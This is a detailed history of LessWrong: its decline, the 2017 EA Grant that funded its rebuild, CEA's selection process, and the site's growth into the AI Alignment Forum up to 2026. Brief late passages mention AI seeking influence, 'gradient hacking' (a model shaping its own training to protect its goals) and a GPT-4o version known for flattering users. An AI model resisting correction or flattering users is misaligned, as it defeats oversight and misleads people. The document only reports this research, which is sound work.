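# The 2017 EA Grant for the Relaunch of LessWrong

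## LessWrong's decline and the plan to rebuild it, up to summer 2017

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, gave Oliver Habryka £58,825 to build a new version of the discussion site LessWrong. The grant was the largest in the first round of EA Grants, a programme CEA opened that June, mainly for individuals with small projects.

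LessWrong is a public forum and group blog on reasoning and artificial intelligence. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky founded the new site in early 2009 and used his old posts as its first content, according to the EA Forum's entry *LessWrong*. He had arranged the posts in "sequences", thematic series meant to be read in order, and regular users came to assume that everyone in a discussion had read them. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, became a regular contributor soon after the launch. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes a user received were added up into a score called karma. At its peak, the site had more than 15,000 pageviews a day, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*.

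Much of this history involves two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, does research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a US charity that develops and teaches reasoning techniques, mostly in person.

### Why activity fell

Around 2013 many of the core members stopped posting. Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and published most of his writing there. Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving are less clear. The EA Forum entry names fan fiction, while the Alignment Forum's version of *History of Less Wrong* puts more weight on MIRI, which had gained enough supporters for him to do AI research instead of building a community. CFAR worked largely offline, and more of the site's social life moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2015 activity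 was a fraction of what it had been. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) describes a steady decline through 2015 and 2016, by which time some people had declared the site dead.

The site lost its best writers partly because the projects around it were doing well. Their departure explains the missing posts, but users disagreed about why other writers didn't take their place.

In November 2016 a user named Alexandros argued that LessWrong should have been an aggregator, a page of links to writing hosted elsewhere, like the technology site Hacker News. Because it was a community blog, authors had to publish on LessWrong or go without discussion there, and strong writers like their independence. Alexandros thought the site had lost Hanson on the first day for this reason, and that the custom of avoiding politics had later helped to drive Alexander out. Another user in the same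 thread argued nearly the opposite, that the site had been too open and had done nothing about a large influx of newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy without reading the sequences. A third replied that "read the sequences" was often a bad answer, since the same objection might already be in the comments on the sequences with no response, and that overusing the phrase made LessWrong look like a cult.

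A more practical complaint concerned the software. LessWrong ran on a modified copy of the code behind Reddit, the link-sharing forum, taken in about 2009. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), the post in which Habryka presented the new site to its first testers, described the old code as complex and monolithic, and reported that almost every developer who tried to contribute gave up. One user counted at least five times when somebody offered to make a few small changes and, a few weeks later, admitted to having run out of time and energy. Habryka gave the example of the link post, which simply points to an article elsewhere. He wrote that adding this feature to the old site meant three weeks of obtaining permissions and hiring a contractor who first had to understand the Reddit code, while he could build it on the new site in an afternoon. A good part of those three weeks went to permissions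 and hiring rather than code.

Users also abused the voting system. *Timeline of the rationality community* records that a user named Eugine_Nier ran a hostile downvoting campaign in 2014 and apparently returned under another name that December. A year later the site banned VoiceOfRa for retaliatory downvoting. Moderators had few ways to detect "sockpuppets", fake accounts that let one person cast many votes, and the few people who did the work tended to burn out. One user wrote in 2017 that the thought of one person dominating a whole discussion this way made writing for LessWrong less appealing.

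The Reddit code and the fake accounts probably did more to prevent the site's recovery than to start its decline. The site had run on the same code during its best years, and the recorded cases of vote abuse came after the leading writers had begun to leave.

Habryka argued that the cause underlying all of these was that nobody had the motivation, the mandate and the resources to fix anything. He thought that any online platform decays unless someone works to prevent it, so the question to ask was why LessWrong should have succeeded in the first place. He included himself in the criticism. For some months he had put off working on the site because he vaguely expected Arbital, another online platform then in development, to solve its problems, although Arbital had never really promised to. This explanation suited the remedy Habryka was offering, a dedicated team with authority over the site,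 but he was not the first to give it. Ten months earlier, Alexandros had complained that no one could tell who owned, moderated or was working on LessWrong, and that a part-time development team was barely better than none, since having no team would at least invite somebody to step in.

### The argument for a single conversation

Alexandros was replying to the post that did most to turn these complaints into a project, Anna Salamon's (2016) *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, started from the premise that the world was in serious danger and that the rationality and effective altruism communities had a real chance of helping. To do so, she argued, they had to think cumulatively about technical problems in AI safety and the wider situation in which those problems arise. This required a conversation in which people answered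 one another, shared terms, built on arguments that had held up, and took notice when somebody pointed out an error. Such a conversation needed a common body of reading and one place where a good post would reliably find readers. LessWrong had once been that place. In late 2016, Salamon wrote, good work was still appearing, but it was scattered, and nobody could assume that five people in a room had read the same things.

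Much of this argument holds even if one doubts the opening premise, because any group that wants to build on its own ideas has to be able to find them. It is weaker as an argument for LessWrong in particular, since Salamon allowed for "another" locus in the title, and Alexandros, who also wanted to unite the community, would have archived the old site in favour of a new aggregator.

Alexandros had called for a "benevolent dictator for life", the half-joking title that open-source software projects give to a person with the final say. In the thread, Salamon proposed Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver and already had administrator powers. She suspected he had been deferring to people who spent little time on the site. Most of those who replied agreed, though some wanted to consider other names and one disliked the "for life". Graves held off accepting so that other candidates could come forward.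 When somebody asked who had the power to appoint anyone, the reply was an offer to find the relevant people at MIRI and at Trike Apps, a firm that helped develop the site. Habryka later said Graves had been "somewhat unanimously" declared benevolent dictator.

### The team and the order of events

Graves had been trying to revive the site since 2015, when he wrote a post titled "Lesswrong 2.0". He wrote in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) that he had taken on the job of organising the work, but lacked some of the core skills and never quite had the time to make it his first priority. He talked to Habryka in 2017 (he says only "earlier this year"), and Habryka joined and did most of the work from then on. Habryka had previously worked at CEA, and later wished he had left for Arbital and LessWrong about nine months sooner.

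By June, Habryka and Ben Pace were working on the site full-time, and Graves was giving part-time support and oversight from MIRI. Habryka was the main programmer and also interviewed dozens of users. Pace, who Habryka said was effectively running the project with him, worked on discussion and moderation norms. Eric Rogstad helped with the new site's architecture, Harmanas Chopra with the karma system and the interviews, and Raymond Arnold with web development. Legally, it was a project of CFAR, which helped with the accounting and allowed donors to claim tax benefits.

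Habryka had probably been working on the relaunch for two or three weeks when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made EA Grants public, which matters for judging what the grant made possible. On 15 September 2017, Habryka wrote of having been the main person on the project for the last four months. That is a round figure, but it puts the start in about the middle of May. CEA first presented EA Grants in public at its EA Global conference in Boston, according to *CEA update, May 2017* (2017), and the *EA Newsletter* of 6 May (2017) gives the conference dates as 2 to 4 June. The written call for applications, Max Dalton's *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* (2017), followed on 9 June and set a deadline of 1 July. Habryka posted a roadmap of features on 17 June and *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* on 18 June, according to LessWrong's archive for that month. Invited testers were already using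 a version of the site about two weeks before applications closed.

### Three bottlenecks

The June post listed a modern codebase, effective moderation and an updated culture as the main goals. Habryka gave a fuller diagnosis in September, when he already had CEA's money, so it is evidence of his thinking about the site, not of the case he had made to CEA. He saw three bottlenecks that remained once the site had someone in charge.

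He thought the largest was building common knowledge. Much of the community's discussion had moved to Facebook, where a good argument has no title, is awkward to link to and is forgotten within a week. Habryka wrote that the community could not build on its best ideas of the past five years because it did not know what they were. He compared it to a physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and a single textbook about ten years old. In a working science, journals publish new results and the best of these go into textbooks, which give the next generation its starting point. He wanted the new site to have a similar canon, which could add good enough posts and change in response to strong enough criticism.

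The second bottleneck was the ratio of good posts to the rest. The old site split its posts between "Main", for polished work, and "Discussion", for everything else. People lost the confidence to post in Main, and Discussion showed the newest posts first regardless of quality. Habryka wanted to let inexperienced people write, but to show their posts to a small audience first and move them to the front page only if a moderator or a trusted user promoted them.

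Moderation was the third. Habryka asked for a system that moderators would enjoy using and that would show people why a moderator had stepped in and how to do better. Part of the system would defend against fake accounts by letting moderators see who had voted for a post and cancel a user's votes. The June post also proposed spreading the tiring decisions across a fairly large group of trusted users, who could hide comments or temporarily suspend a heated thread.

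### Scott Alexander's doubts

Alexander was not convinced that a revival could work. In a Reddit comment, which Habryka quoted in his September post and called recent, Alexander traced the trouble to Yudkowsky's unusual gifts. Yudkowsky could write about decision theory, metaphysics and self-help and make them seem parts of one philosophy, but when other people took up the same subjects, the site looked like a random bulletin board. He could also write about fields that attract crackpots without being dull or sounding like a crackpot himself, which few of his successors managed. The site became embarrassing, respected writers went elsewhere, and posting on LessWrong became a sign that one was new and did not know better. Alexander granted that a revival might break this last vicious circle, but he feared that the existing projects were ignoring what had started it and would fail as a result.

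In reply, Habryka compared newcomers to undergraduates, who say naive things about their field for years before they can contribute to it. He argued that a community that encourages newcomers to hold opinions should expect even more of this. His interviews with leading commenters suggested that people had usually needed three to six months before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months before they posted often. On this view, the remedy was to spare everyone else from reading the early attempts. He reduced most of Alexander's list to failures of sorting and of enforcing norms, which software and moderators could address.

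That reply addresses the embarrassment well but Yudkowsky's absence less well, because a better front page can only promote what somebody has written. Habryka named people he thought could write on the same range of subjects without sounding like crackpots, including Salamon, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, and Alexander himself, but at least one of them, Alexander, had a successful blog and little need of another outlet. A user who commented on the September plan made the point more generally, writing that readers and writers each go where the other already is, and that it was not clear any of the proposed changes would address that problem directly. As of June, the team had two things to offer established authors, which were automatic copying of posts from their own blogs to LessWrong and the power to moderate the discussion underneath.

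## The 2017 grant: selection, amount and stated reasons

### Where the money came from

CEA could offer grants in June 2017 because it already had the money. Its earlier programme for small projects, EA Ventures, had tried to match applicants with donors, and one EA Forum user recalled that it failed mainly for lack of funds. That user asked whether EA Grants had the same problem. According to a reply in the comments under Dalton's announcement, a large donor had fully funded EA Grants with donations given for that purpose.

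The answer did not include the donor's name. The most likely candidate is Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommended $2.5 million in general support for CEA in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's write-up of that grant, *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017), lists partial funding of EA Grants among the intended uses, along with new staff, higher salaries, conferences and local groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) states that CEA expected to pass on about half of the $2.5 million, either through EA Grants or in separate grants to local groups. The announcement also disclosed that Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, was a CEA trustee.

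Open Philanthropy was probably the main source of the first round's money, but these documents do not show that it was the only one. The word "partial" means there could have been another donor, and general support is not quite the same as a donation for one purpose.

### How CEA chose the recipients

In June CEA capped grants at £100,000 per applicant and £500,000 for the year. It would judge applicants on their commitment to effective altruism, their ability and drive, their project plan, and how the project fitted into their career. It listed public outreach on rationality among the work it would consider, so LessWrong was a plausible candidate from the start.

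CEA deliberately set a strict character limit on the application form. It thought that long proposals would take applicants and assessors more work than grants of this size justified, and it accepted that the limit would disadvantage projects that are hard to explain briefly. Habryka's application must therefore have been far shorter than the site plan he published in September.

The Centre for Effective Altruism described the selection in an update that September. It had received 722 applications. Three staff members first rejected the 413 that clearly did not meet the criteria. They then scored the remaining 309 on track record, values and plans, weighting each category by how well they thought it predicted a project's success. They worked from anonymised applications up to this point. They then ranked the applicants by combined score and went down the list, discussing those they disagreed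 on. With most of three people's time available for two weeks, they chose 63 applicants to interview.

Most of the 63 candidates had three ten-minute interviews. Each interviewer focused on one of the three categories and could revise the written scores. When CEA could not judge a candidate's skills, it arranged a fourth interview with a technical expert. Candidates the staff already knew well had only one interview. CEA did not say whether Habryka, a former employee, was among them.

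The team worked down the new ranking, assigning sums until it had used up the money. It then adjusted each sum for its confidence in the score, the project's risks, what would happen without the grant, and what the applicant could do with a little more or less. CEA chose 22 applicants, 3% of those who applied, and passed another 11 to Open Philanthropy. It allocated £369,924 and kept the rest of the £500,000 for recipients who performed well.

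### The award in pounds and dollars

CEA published a list of the awards, but the individual amounts given here come from a copy in a spreadsheet that an anonymous critic of the movement's grantmaking compiled about two years later. The copy seems to be reliable but missing one award. Its 20 awards add up to £366,244, which is £3,680 less than CEA's total, and none of them is for global health and development, a category that received about 1% of the money. A single missing award of £3,680 would account for that 1% and bring the number of awards to 21. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), which appeared in December, also gives the number of projects as 21, although the September update gives 22.

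Habryka's £58,825 was the largest award by a wide margin. The philosopher Theron Pummer received £45,242 for writing on ethics and effective altruism, and Duncan Sabien received £44,120 to develop a rationality course for 12- to 14-year-olds. The median award was about £14,700, a quarter of Habryka's.

Ben Pace received a separate grant of £5,150. CEA described his project as community infrastructure for the rationality and effective altruism communities. Most of the work would be on LessWrong, but Pace was also considering other projects, such as workshops in Europe, so the sum of the two awards slightly overstates what CEA gave to the site.

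| Award | Pounds | Dollars at $1.36 | Dollars at $1.30 | Share of the £369,924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | £58,825 | $80,002 | $76,473 | 15.9% |
| Pace | £5,150 | $7,004 | $6,695 | 1.4% |
| Both | £63,975 | $87,006 | $83,168 | 17.3% |

The dollar figures for the grant differ because it was converted from pounds at two exchange rates. Habryka wrote in September 2017 that CEA had given the project $80,000. The later spreadsheet lists $76,473 because its compiler converted the pounds at $1.30, roughly the rate in CEA's June announcement.

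Habryka's figure is probably the original one. At $1.36 to the pound, several other awards also convert to almost exactly round dollar amounts, including Sabien's at $60,000 and two of £14,710 at $20,000 each. CEA seems to have set these awards in dollars and converted them to pounds for the list. By the same reasoning, Pace's award was $7,000.

### What CEA said about its reasons

CEA published a short description of the project but no reasoning for the award. According to the description, Habryka and a partner would improve the site's moderation system, code and design, and encourage top contributors to post there. The description does not mention AI.

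CEA filed the grant under "Effective Altruism Community". It filed the awards that dealt directly with AI under "Long-Term Future", including £28,630 to Amanda Askell for a book on the ethics and risks of AI and £18,385 to Katja Grace for research on forecasting AI progress. The filing is reasonable evidence that CEA saw LessWrong mainly as a meeting place for a community rather than an AI safety project. It is weaker evidence that AI played no part in the decision, because CEA's best guess in 2017 was that improving the long-term future was the best way to help others, and it valued the community partly as a means to that end. When a commenter pointed out that the two categories had received 65% and 33% of the money, a CEA employee replied that they had not predicted so extreme a split, but had expected both categories to do better than global development or animal welfare, given CEA's priorities.

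The general reasons in the September update fit the LessWrong grant fairly well. CEA believed that small funding gaps were holding up many good projects, because large foundations did not notice them and small donors had no time to assess them. It expected early-stage projects to vary more in their results but to have more room to grow. Individuals were also cheap to fund. Most applicants asked for no more than a charity would pay its staff, whereas CEA estimated that an organisation often spends 1.7 times an employee's salary on overhead.

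CEA also cared more about applicants' values than about how well they had defined their projects, since it could not supervise them closely. Other things being equal, it preferred people who had already done the same kind of work well, as volunteers or from unselfish motives. Habryka had already started work on the site, which must have counted in his favour if the assessors applied this preference. In December CEA announced that it would go further and judge applicants mostly on their own merits instead of their specific plans.

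None of this explains why LessWrong received four times the median award. CEA did not try to value the projects it funded on a common scale, and preferred those that seemed "robustly positive should they work". That preference is a reason to fund a project, but it does not help much in choosing between £15,000 and £60,000.

### "£60,000 to revamp LessWrong"

In the comments under the September update, an EA Forum user asked why CEA had chosen these particular grants and how it had set the amounts. The user gave LessWrong as an example, saying that £60,000 sounded like a lot of money and that they were struggling to imagine what Habryka would spend it on.

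Two people defended the figure. One said that the old LessWrong had probably taken years of work and had dozens of features not available ready-made. Starting the EA Forum had taken a couple of months, and this commenter expected LessWrong to need ten times as much coding, plus more design and moderation, so the whole job could easily take one or two person-years. The other, writing as a member of the LessWrong team, estimated that the Reddit code behind the old site represented at least ten person-years of programming. The new site had its own code, which had taken the team about one person-year so far and was less than half finished. That did not include interviews with writers or work on the site's norms.

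The defenders were right about the cost. If £58,825 paid for one or two person-years of work, that is about £29,000 to £59,000 per person-year, before hosting and other expenses, which is not much for a programmer. Habryka said the grant and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad would go to salaries and maintenance. CEA made no grants for longer than a year in this round, and the project had two full-time workers.

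The commenter had also asked why CEA chose this project over others, which an estimate of programming time does not explain. The member of the LessWrong team agreed that CEA should explain itself. The team member, who as a beneficiary was likely to favor the program, thought EA Grants was the best thing CEA had done in two or three years and that it could be far more useful if people knew the reasons for CEA's decisions. CEA did not reply to either request.

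CEA publicly estimated that about a quarter of the projects in the round would not have happened without a grant. It thought the rest would have gone ahead with less time, because the recipients would have looked for money elsewhere, taken paid work or gone into debt. CEA did not say which group LessWrong was in, but the team's early start suggests it was in the second.

### Conflicts of interest

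CEA disclosed that many of its assessors knew many of the applicants. It regarded involvement in the community as evidence that an applicant shared its values, so the people it most wanted to fund were often people its staff had met or worked with. One assessor, whom CEA did not name, had applied for a grant.

CEA chose to rely on procedure rather than exclude applicants on these grounds. It anonymised the written applications and tied scores to observable features of a person's record and plans, to reduce the influence of general impressions. Staff had to declare any conflict with a finalist, and anyone with a conflict was replaced as interviewer and took no part in the decision. CEA referred some proposals outside its expertise to Open Philanthropy. The assessor who had applied went through the same process as everybody else, and the team kept him out of every discussion of his own application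 and hid his score and rank from him.

These rules are sensible, but hiding Habryka's name can't have done much to conceal his identity. His roadmap for the new LessWrong was already public, so anyone who followed the community would have recognised a proposal to rebuild the site. The interviews were not anonymous for any applicant. Recusal was therefore the protection that mattered, and CEA did not publish who recused themselves from which decisions.

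The critic who compiled the spreadsheet noted that the largest award had gone to the former director of strategy of CEA's US branch. By the critic's count, 56% of the money in the "Effective Altruism Community" category went to rationality projects based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and another 27% to philosophy projects connected with Oxford. The critic, who admitted having applied unsuccessfully for funding, did not accuse anyone of bad faith and blamed the ordinary tendency to favour people one knows. The percentages could also reflect who applied, as CEA said it had received fewer strong applications in global development than it expected. They show how much the round depended on a few overlapping networks, but not that CEA treated Habryka's application improperly.

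### Whether the money went to Habryka or to CFAR

The list names Habryka as the recipient, but LessWrong 2.0 was legally a project of CFAR. Another commenter noticed this and asked CEA which of the grants to named individuals were going to organisations. CEA confirmed that some were, but it had not thought of publishing which ones. It was open to the idea but unsure whether it would raise privacy concerns.

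Who received the money mattered because anyone CEA paid directly had to treat the grant as personal income. CEA also said that five grants involved money for several people. It paid an institution for four of them and, for the fifth, an individual who had not yet chosen the other recipient. If the grant to Habryka "and a partner" was one of the five, CFAR probably received the money, since Habryka already had a partner in Pace. This also fits CFAR's role in the project's accounting, but CEA never confirmed it for this grant.

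### The end of EA Grants and the missing evaluation

Soon after the round, somebody asked CEA whether it would evaluate the completed projects. An employee who was about to leave the programme said it would, though CEA was still working out the details. It would at least check whether recipients had done what they set out to do, partly for legal reasons, and it hoped to make rough numerical estimates of the value they had produced. The employee described this as a recommendation rather than a plan.

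In its December review, CEA wrote that it was hard to assess the full impact of the grants so soon, but it listed some "early wins". The first was that the new LessWrong website was "being well used". CEA supported this with a link to Habryka's strategy document, which he wrote before the site opened to the public, so it could not show how many people were using the site.

At that point, CEA planned to budget about £2 million for the programme in 2018 and keep applications open all year. Several times during 2018, it announced a round but did not open it. According to a commenter on a later update, CEA made about $850,000 of grants that year through referrals. It took public applications again in September. Nobody at CEA worked on EA Grants full-time until December 2018.

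Nicole Ross, who took over that month, found that CEA had kept poor records of applications and decisions, and that staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without writing them down. At least one recipient had waited about a year for payment. In *Update on CEA's EA Grants program*, Ross (2019) wrote that some grants seemed exciting or promising, some raised concerns, and others lacked the information she needed to judge them. She did not say which grants belonged in which group. Because its records were poor, CEA may no longer have had a full account of why it chose LessWrong.

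Ross introduced a consistent process for evaluating completed grants, but she doubted that the programme still filled a gap. Many of its applicants were also applying to EA Funds, which pools donors' money for fund managers to distribute. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in *CEA's 2019 annual review* that EA Grants made 11 more grants, worth $199,862, in 2019 and early 2020. In April 2020 Ross announced in *Brief update on EA Grants* that the programme was no longer considering new grants, and she referred applicants to EA Funds.

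The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) never published an evaluation of the LessWrong grant. In *Mistakes we've made*, CEA admits that it did not publicly assess the performance of any EA Grants, despite several promises to do so, and that such assessments would very likely have made the programme more effective.

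## The relaunch and its growth into a venue for AI alignment, 2017 to 2026

CEA never evaluated the grant, so the best evidence of what it helped pay for is the site itself. LessWrong 2.0 opened to the public on 20 September 2017 under the temporary name LesserWrong, while the old site kept running.

### What the team built

Habryka and his colleagues abandoned the Reddit code and built the site with current web tools, mainly React, GraphQL and Meteor. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, they chose them because the tools were well documented and suited to a modular design, which makes it easier to change one part of a site without understanding all of it.

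The voting system was more unusual. Habryka wanted people who regularly had good ideas to have more say in what others read, so votes from users with more karma counted for more. At first, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so each extra point of weight required five times as much karma. A user with 25 karma (5²) cast votes worth 2 points, and a user with 625 karma (5⁴) cast votes worth 4.

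This formula gave little protection against fake accounts. Four accounts with 5 karma each had a combined weight of 4, the same as one veteran with 625. Moderators still needed better tools, and Habryka and Raymond Arnold were building some for the open beta that would show an account's IP address. Trusted users, whom the team called the "Sunshine Regiment", would help moderate.

One early tester objected that karma rewarded quantity more than quality. Somebody replied that this was partly deliberate, since it made fake accounts harder to create and bans harder to recover from. The tester still wanted quantity to count for less, and suggested dividing a user's votes by the number of times people had read their work. Another tester pointed out that this would penalise articles that reached a wide audience. Habryka was also experimenting with a system like Google's PageRank, in which a user's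 standing would depend on the standing of the people who upvoted them.

Habryka wanted each new post to be seen first by a small audience, its author's subscribers. Authors with enough karma could promote their own posts to the front page without waiting for a moderator. The front page ranked posts by karma and age, using a formula adapted from Hacker News, so a popular post stayed near the top for a while and then sank. Moderators would also feature about three posts a week, which readers could receive by email.

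### The vote on moving to LessWrong.com

The team had promised veteran users a vote on whether the new site should replace the old one. Only people who had at least 1,000 karma when the team announced the plan in September 2017 could vote. Voting opened on 11 March 2018, and according to *Leaving beta*, the move would not go ahead if more than half of the votes were against it.

*LW migration announcement* reports that 102 of 376 eligible users voted to migrate and 15 to archive the site, or 87% in favour of migrating on a turnout of 31%. At 7 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March, the team pointed the LessWrong.com address to its own server. Old links still worked, and the team added users' old karma to what they had earned on the new site.

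The 87% result is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it appears. The alternative was to close LessWrong to new posts, so even users with serious complaints had a good reason to vote for the new site. One voter left both boxes blank and, in a comment under *Leaving beta*, asked to migrate later, once the team had fixed a comment editor they called "seriously bad". The team had decided to leave beta as soon as the new site had all the core features of the old one, and to improve it further afterwards.

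### The EA Forum adopts the code

CEA had taken over the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, and in the summer of 2018 it chose to rebuild the forum on the LessWrong 2.0 code. Trike Apps, which hosted the old forum, was going to stop at the end of the year and warned that the old software would be hard to move. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement* explains that no ready-made product suited the forum as well, and that writing new software would have repeated much of the LessWrong team's work. The team had also moved its own site from a very similar system, so it knew how to transfer the old posts. CEA saw a risk in relying on new software with few outside contributors, but it arranged formal support from the team and planned to keep the two versions close enough to share improvements.

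This is one of the clearer returns on the 2017 award, since CEA got a working forum from a project it had helped to fund. CEA made the choice after looking at alternatives, although it already knew the team well.

By then users could cast a normal vote or a strong one. On the EA Forum, someone with 1,000 karma would add 2 points by clicking the button and 6 by holding it down. CEA acknowledged that this was more "elitist", but thought people who had contributed a lot should have more say than new users. A commenter worried that the karma system might be subtly harming discussion on LessWrong, for instance by changing what motivated people to write. If so, using it on both sites would expose both communities to the same mistake.

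### The AI Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team announced a beta version of a site for alignment researchers on 10 July 2018 and launched it as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October. The team wanted one place where the 50 to 100 people then working in the field could discuss each other's ideas, whichever organisation they worked for. It wrote that two decades earlier it might have invested in a conference or a journal, but an online forum promised much faster review. The team thanked EA Grants, among others, for the support that led to the Forum. This acknowledgement connects CEA's money to alignment more directly than CEA's own description of the award does.

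In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) described how the team connected the Forum to LessWrong to keep discussion at a high level while still letting newcomers in. Only members could post on the Forum directly, but their posts and comments also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. Members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum, and the site recommended people whose work they promoted often as possible new members. The Forum had its own karma, so a popular writer on LessWrong didn't automatically have high standing among alignment researchers.

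The Forum also replaced MIRI's older forum, and the team imported the older forum's posts. Before the launch, the team asked researchers whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less. The median of the 34 answers was "doesn't matter", and only one person leaned towards contributing less.

The team arranged for three introductory series to appear in daily instalments, to give newcomers a starting point. One was "Embedded Agency" (2018), an illustrated series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. It is about how an agent can reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about, whereas standard theories treat the agent as outside that world. Rohin Shah, who later worked at DeepMind, wrote that the series gave him some understanding of what MIRI's theoretical work was about.

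Two works from 2019 also became common reference points. "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained on. "What Failure Looks Like", by Paul Christiano, describes how people could gradually lose control of the future as AI systems get better at pursuing what is easy to measure and some learn to seek influence.

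The three works differ in how much they support the idea that the Forum caused alignment research to exist. "Risks from Learned Optimization" was also a research paper and would have found readers elsewhere. Christiano had his own blog but published "What Failure Looks Like" only on the Forum, as Lightcone Infrastructure (the LessWrong team's name since 2021) pointed out in its 2024 fundraising post. Lightcone concluded that the vast majority of such work would not have been published without the Forum. This is probably too strong, because MIRI already had a forum and several of the authors had other outlets. Lightcone's more modest claim, that a good audience leads people to write up what they would otherwise keep private, has some direct support. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more comfortable polishing and posting dialogues that had been private.

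By the Forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Some of the vocabulary is still in use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) credits a LessWrong post of October 2019 with coining "gradient hacking", which means a model influencing its own training, for example to protect its goals from change.

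### How much of the field is there

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), a survey of alignment writing, provides the best measure of this growth from outside Lightcone. It covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, an archive where researchers share papers before or instead of formal publication. The number of Forum posts had risen from fewer than 20 in 2017, before the Forum existed, to more than 400 a year. Theoretical work was concentrated on the Forum and applied work on arXiv.

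A post is often much less work than a paper, so the three-to-one ratio does not mean that three quarters of alignment research was on the Forum. It is also hard to credit the site with the growth, because the whole field was expanding and a competent forum would have grown with it. Kirchner and colleagues' corrected count of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the Forum.

Members of the same project also surveyed researchers about their working habits in March 2022. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, by Thibodeau and colleagues, reports that about half of the respondents shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. There were only 22 responses, and regular users of the Forum were probably overrepresented because the call for participants was posted to the same community. One respondent skipped most of the posts there because they did not get "at the core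 of the problem".

If the field depends this much on one site, that could be a weakness. *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests that a small field which publishes and reviews its work in one place might come to think alike. The author had no direct evidence of this, but the concern follows naturally from Salamon's 2016 case for a single conversation, because the shared reading that lets people build on each other's ideas can also give them the same blind spots.

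AI safety research later moved away from agent foundations, the subject the Forum opened with and the theoretical field of "Embedded Agency". According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on threat modelling and on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The size of the fall is uncertain because, judging by the percentages, the 2020 total may have been as few as 34 papers, and much of the theory on the Forum never became a paper. Even so, most published safety research now concerns language models, which the Forum's first series hardly discussed.

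The choice of a forum over a journal has also come up again, because a group whose advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is setting up *An Alignment Journal*. This suggests that some people in the field want a kind of review that the Forum does not provide.

### Traffic and AI-written posts

Almost all the figures for LessWrong as a whole come from Lightcone Infrastructure's appeals for donations. In 2024, Lightcone reported that activity had grown four to five times on almost every measure since 2017, when the site was close to its lowest point. Activity had about doubled compared with the old site's best years, and this comparison is a better test of whether the relaunch did more than restore earlier levels of activity. Lightcone counted about 30,000 additional posts and 100,000 additional comments, with roughly 50 million words in each group.

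The number of visitors is a weaker measure of serious use. Lightcone put annual traffic at around 20 million views from 3 million users, who together spent 12 million minutes on the site, an average of four minutes each. It estimated that the site had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by ordinary standards.

Many of the measures peaked in 2023. Habryka attributed this mostly to the release of ChatGPT and to two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky, a LessWrong post called "List of Lethalities" and an article in *Time*. He thought the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of effective altruist money, had since reduced interest somewhat. So a large part of the rise came from events outside the site, but it was partly because of the relaunch that people who became worried about AI in 2023 found an active discussion and several years of writing on the subject.

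LessWrong's traffic reached a new high in 2025. At the end of that year, Lightcone Infrastructure reported almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65% more sessions and views. Hundreds or thousands of people were coming to the site every day because chatbots recommended it as a good place to discuss AI.

People were also using chatbots to write posts for LessWrong. Submissions more than tripled, and many broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Habryka linked a jump in rejected posts that March to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o known for flattering its users. The team added automatic detection and redesigned the moderators' screen, which cut moderation time by about 40%. By then the number of submissions was a poor measure of the site's health, since a large increase could consist mainly of posts that moderators had to reject.

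Published posts are a better measure, though Lightcone can raise the count itself. In November 2025 it ran Inkhaven, a residency in which 41 writers paid to spend a month publishing a post every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for the rest, so they were not just padding, but the month's count reflects unusual effort. Lightcone was still running LessWrong in late 2026, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, a page about its newer platform for donors.

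### Open Philanthropy's surveys

Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether LessWrong had changed what people did, which traffic does not measure. In late 2020 it surveyed about 200 people it considered promising, most of whom worked on, or were interested in, the long-term future, and asked what had helped them into their work or helped them do it better. It weighted their answers by how valuable it expected their work to be, and compared the resulting "impact points" with what each organisation had spent.

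LessWrong 2.0 cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, $223 for CEA together with the EA Forum, and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a largely volunteer-run summer programme for school students, cost less, at $9. These figures come from Lightcone Infrastructure, which had an obvious interest in publishing them. Open Philanthropy left most of its numerical results out of its report because it did not want to rank organisations publicly.

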